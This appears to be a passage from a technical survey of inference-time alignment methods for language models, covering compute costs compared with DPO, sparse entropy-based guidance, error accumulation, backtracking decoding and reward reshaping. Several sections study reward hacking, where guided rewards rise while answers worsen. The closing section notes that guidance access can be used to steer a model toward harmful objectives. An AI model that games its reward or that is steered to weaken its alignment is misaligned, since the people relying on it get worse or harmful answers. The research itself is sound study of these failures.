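After enough answers, guidance uses more compute than a fine-tuning run. The training settings of Rashid and colleagues imply that HH-RLHF has about 146,000 pairs. If each response and its prompt total 300 tokens, one pass over the data covers 88 million tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, and DPO also runs the untuned model on the same text. By this rough estimate, the whole run takes as much compute as generating 350 million tokens with the base model.

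Dividing this by the extra work per token gives the break-even point. The last two rows account for training the scorer or the small pair, and the last row assumes the alternative is running DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Extra work per token | 100-token answers before DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DeAL, k = 10, l = 32 | 320 | 11,000 |
| Best-of-10, or blocks with ten candidates | 9 | 390,000 |
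| PARGS on a 7B model, left-to-right scorer | 0.47 | 7 million |
| Implicit values, 7B pair on a 70B model | 0.2 | 16 million |

A service that generates 100,000 answers a day would reach these break-even points in under three hours for DeAL, four days for best-of-10, ten weeks for the scorer and about five months for the implicit values. Measured in money, each would probably come sooner, because generating tokens one at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

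The break-even point rises when training takes more compute. Stiennon and colleagues spent 320 GPU-days on PPO. At 1,000 tokens a second, a GPU would generate 28 billion tokens in that time, 80 times the DPO figure, and DeAL would break even after about 860,000 answers. Failed runs and additional objectives also add to the compute needed for fine-tuning. The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Judged by compute alone, DeAL makes sense for trying out an objective or for rare requests, while a small scorer can remain practical for a busy service.

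### Guiding only at uncertain tokens

One way to cut the cost is to guide fewer tokens. SIA, the method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, consults its value model only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 for most models and objectives. At that threshold, SIA would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged when two tokens are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.69. With three equally likely tokens, the entropy rises to 1.10, and SIA would score the ten most probable tokens and adjust their probabilities.

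The researchers compared this entropy rule with guiding random tokens, the first tokens of the response, or tokens where the model's attention moved to more distant text, and the entropy rule worked best. Guiding only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the budget was small, but worse on ordinary instructions. This is consistent with the location of the uncertain tokens, which were mostly near the start of responses to harmful requests but spread throughout responses to ordinary ones.

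The value model is as large as the base model in the main tests, so guiding every token adds about ten forward passes per token. Guiding 20% of tokens adds two, and this was usually enough to match best-of-8. The paper estimates that this takes about a quarter of the computation of best-of-8. That estimate omits the passes needed for the value model to process unguided tokens and for best-of-8 to score its eight responses. With both included, SIA takes 3.8 passes per token and best-of-8 takes 16, so SIA still needs only about a quarter as many.

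Quality usually peaked when SIA guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. As a check on the reward model, GPT-4o rated answers to 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 AlpacaEval instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. The "instruct" column shows results for the developer's own fine-tuned version of the model.

| Base model | Test | Unguided | Every token guided | SIA | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
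| Qwen3-1.7B | HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

SIA did about as well as guiding every token. With SIA, the Qwen models also matched or beat their instruct versions, but the Llama model remained far behind its instruct version. The paper says that guided Llama base models match the instruct versions on safety, but these ratings do not support that for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes Llama's remaining gap on the other tests to the base model's repetitive, less fluent text, which guidance can only partly correct.

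SIA can also reduce the number of responses that best-of-N needs. At equal quality, adding SIA cut generation time from 59 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B, from 85 to 9 with Qwen3-4B and from 51 to 3 with Llama-3.2-3B. Memory use roughly doubled because the value model also had to be loaded. These tests used a batch size of 1, so the speedup may be smaller on a system that generates many responses in parallel.

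The paper acknowledges that a low-entropy token can still be important. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a dangerous request with "Sure", the entropy can be as low as 0.2, and SIA would not intervene at the word where the model agrees to help. The method could therefore miss the cases where the base model is most confidently wrong.

### How small errors add up

Guiding every token also creates more chances for an inaccurate scorer to ruin the answer. Suppose that, at each token, correct guidance would have a 0.1% chance of choosing a word that ruins the answer. If β = 0.1 and the scorer overrates that word by 0.23, its odds rise tenfold, to about 1%. The chance of avoiding every such word then falls from 90% to 37% over 100 tokens, and from 67% to 2% over 400.

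Rohatgi and colleagues study how errors of this kind grow with length. They measure the total variation distance between the guided model and the correct one, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never produce the same response. In their example with the tokens a, b and c, where the scorer slightly overrates a, the distance grows at least in proportion to

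ε√T

until it nears its maximum, where ε is the relative error in the values and T is the length of the response. An answer four times as long therefore needs values twice as accurate to stay equally close to the correct distribution.

The scorer's errors accumulate because the decoder normalizes probabilities at every token. Let W(y≤t) be the scorer's estimate of exp(V_soft/β). At each step, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability of the next token by the W of the extended prefix, then divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. With exact values, that sum equals W(y≤t), so the intermediate values cancel over a whole response. Training a network by regression doesn't guarantee this equality. If the mismatch is 1% at every token and always in the same direction, the response's probability is wrong by a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens.

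Implicit values can avoid the problem because they are always exact for some reward, so they cancel in this way even if that reward is not the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such errors do not grow with length. They suggest that this explains why implicit values worked better than explicit ones for guiding single tokens in the tests of Integrated Value Guidance. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the values cancel exactly only when the pair guides its own untuned model, and those tests used small pairs to guide other models.

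### A decoder that can go back

VGB, the backtracking decoder of Rohatgi and colleagues, is meant to repair errors in explicit values. From the current prefix, it chooses its next move at random, with these weights:

- Adding token z has the weight π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · W(y≤t, z).
- Deleting the last token has the weight W(y≤t).

Suppose the first token is equally likely to be good or bad, with true values of W of 8 and 1, and the scorer's estimates show the difference only one token late. Both tokens then get an estimated W of 4.5, and ordinary guidance chooses the bad one half the time. After the bad token, every continuation has a W of 1, so VGB goes back with probability 4.5/(4.5 + 1), or 82%. After the good token, the continuations have a W of 8, and VGB goes back only 36% of the time. When VGB first gets past this point, it is on the good branch 78% of the time. The correct share is 89%,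 and VGB approaches it as it keeps moving back and forth.

If every estimate of W is within a fixed factor of the true value and the decoder has the exact reward of finished responses, VGB can get as close to the RLHF optimum as the user wants at any length. But the number of steps in a run grows with the square of the length, and VGB has to start again if a run ends on an unfinished response. With these restarts, a simple version takes time proportional to the cube of the length, which a modification reduces to the square. If the estimates are accurate only on average, VGB is guaranteed only to give most good responses a probability not too far below the correct one, and the proven number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length.

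The experiments stop VGB the first time it finishes a response, which is faster but can bias the results. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with ordinary tokenwise guidance. The types of object in the test cases and the number of distinct ones were about the same with both methods. When the task was to write a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

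These tasks have exact rules, and the other tests used balanced brackets and artificial sequences, so it is unclear how much backtracking would improve harmlessness or helpfulness. A chat service would also have to hold back the text until VGB finished, because VGB might otherwise delete words the user had already read.

### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A perfect value function for a flawed reward still leads to flawed answers, so accurate values would not solve the second problem. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two effects of strong guidance. In over-steering, the text degenerates and the reward falls, as Khanov and colleagues had observed with ARGS. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

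Using ARGS to guide Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF led to reward hacking when the guidance was strong. GPT-4 compared 300 of the guided answers with unguided ones. At a guidance strength of 0.5, there was no sign of hacking. As the strength rose to 2, the average reward increased, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. Choosing the strength by reward alone would therefore have been a mistake.

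Best-of-N can also over-optimise, as it did on MMLU-Pro in Lin and Zhang's 2026 tests. But its divergence from the base model is limited. For best-of-10, it is at most 1.40 over a whole response. Tokenwise guidance has no such limit. If two next tokens are equally likely and their rewards differ by 2, guidance at a strength of 2 adds a divergence of 0.60 at that token, so three such tokens exceed the best-of-10 limit.

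Guiding fewer tokens reduces this risk. When SIA's value model guided every token of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, stronger guidance could lower the reward considerably. When it guided only the uncertain tokens, the models tolerated stronger guidance and reached higher rewards.

Sometimes guidance fails at every strength. Wang and colleagues could not get Controlled Decoding to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF. With one reward model, results got worse as soon as guidance was applied, and with another, the best setting raised the reward by only 0.06. Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples did not help. ARGS did improve the same model, so the problem was probably the learned value estimates.

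### Reshaping the reward

Capping the reward is a simple defence against reward hacking. In the Qwen3-8B test, Wang and colleagues capped each token's reward at 5 or 2. This lowered the average reward, but at high guidance strengths GPT-4 judged the answers better than those from uncapped ARGS. With the cap of 2, there was no reward hacking at any strength they tried. A cap works because a reward between 0 and B can change the odds between two options by at most a factor of exp(B/β). ARGS applies the cap to each token separately, so the total change can still grow with the answer's length.

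A plain cap gives good and excellent answers the same reward if both exceed it. Wang and colleagues therefore ask which reward between 0 and B would produce the best answers. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first player chooses the reward that guides the decoder, to maximize the average of the user's original reward. The second player is a decoder that follows the RLHF optimum for the chosen reward.

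In one example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user's rewards for these answers are 1 and 2, respectively, and β is 1. Guidance with these rewards raises the neutral answer to 23%, for an average reward of 1.23. If the decoder instead uses rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 69%, and the average under the user's original rewards rises to 1.69.

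The best choice turns out to be a threshold. Responses above it get the maximum reward B, and those below it get 0. Making a response more probable raises the average only if that response is better than the current average. Every better-than-average response should therefore get as much reward as possible, and every worse one as little as possible. The threshold m equals the average reward of the resulting model and solves

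E[w · (r − m)] = 0

where E averages over the base model's responses, and w is exp(B/β) for responses with a reward of at least m and 1 for the rest. In the example, with B = 3, the solution is 1.69. The program estimates the threshold for each prompt from ten responses and finds m by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie.

A sharp threshold is fragile, because a tiny difference in the original reward can change the new one from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smooth version:

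new reward = B · σ(α(r − m))

where α sets how steep the transition is. For ARGS, they calculate the threshold anew at each token from the scores of the ten candidates. This adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer that already takes 14 seconds. For Controlled Decoding, they reshape the rewards before training the scorer, so decoding takes no longer.

The example shows a benefit from reshaping only because it ignores the penalty for moving away from the base model. On the RLHF objective, which includes that penalty, the original rewards score 1.16 and the reshaped ones 0.69. With only two possible answers, reshaping also has the same effect as tripling the guidance strength. With many answers, the two methods differ because reshaping doesn't reward an extreme score more than a good one, and a reward model's errors are likely to matter most at extreme scores.

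In the main tests, with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reshaping raised the average reward in all six comparisons with ordinary ARGS or Controlled Decoding, by 0.10 to 0.32. GPT-4 judged the new answers at least as good in 59% to 75% of cases. This counts ties in favour of the new method, so the lower figures may not reflect a clear preference. Wang and colleagues had set the ordinary methods to the best strength before hacking or over-steering began, so the results show an improvement over well-adjusted guidance. The evidence that limiting rewards prevents hacking comes mainly from the capping test.

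Guiding the decoder with one reward model also raised the scores from a second, though sometimes only slightly. Reshaping raised the second model's reward from 3.20 to 3.40 in one test and from −0.97 to −0.66 in another, but only from −4.58 to −4.52 in a third. The two reward models in the third test disagreed on 40% of pairs of responses, so optimising for one could do little to raise the other's score.

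### Who can use guidance, and where it protects

The methods need different kinds of access to the base model. Best-of-N needs only finished responses. Blockwise selection must be able to continue a partial response, which some commercial services do not allow. ARGS, PARGS and DeAL also need the probabilities of the top k tokens. SIA needs the whole distribution, or a good approximation of it, to calculate its entropy. The Controlled Decoding scorer of Wang and colleagues reads the base model's internal representations, so in practice only someone who has the weights can use it.

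The same access lets anyone weaken a model's alignment by guiding it toward a harmful objective.

Guidance protects users only while the operator runs it. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a copy run without the guide behaves like the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so copies keep its effects, although further training can remove them. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore cannot rely on guidance to keep it harmless, but one who offers the model only through a controlled service can apply the guide to every request.
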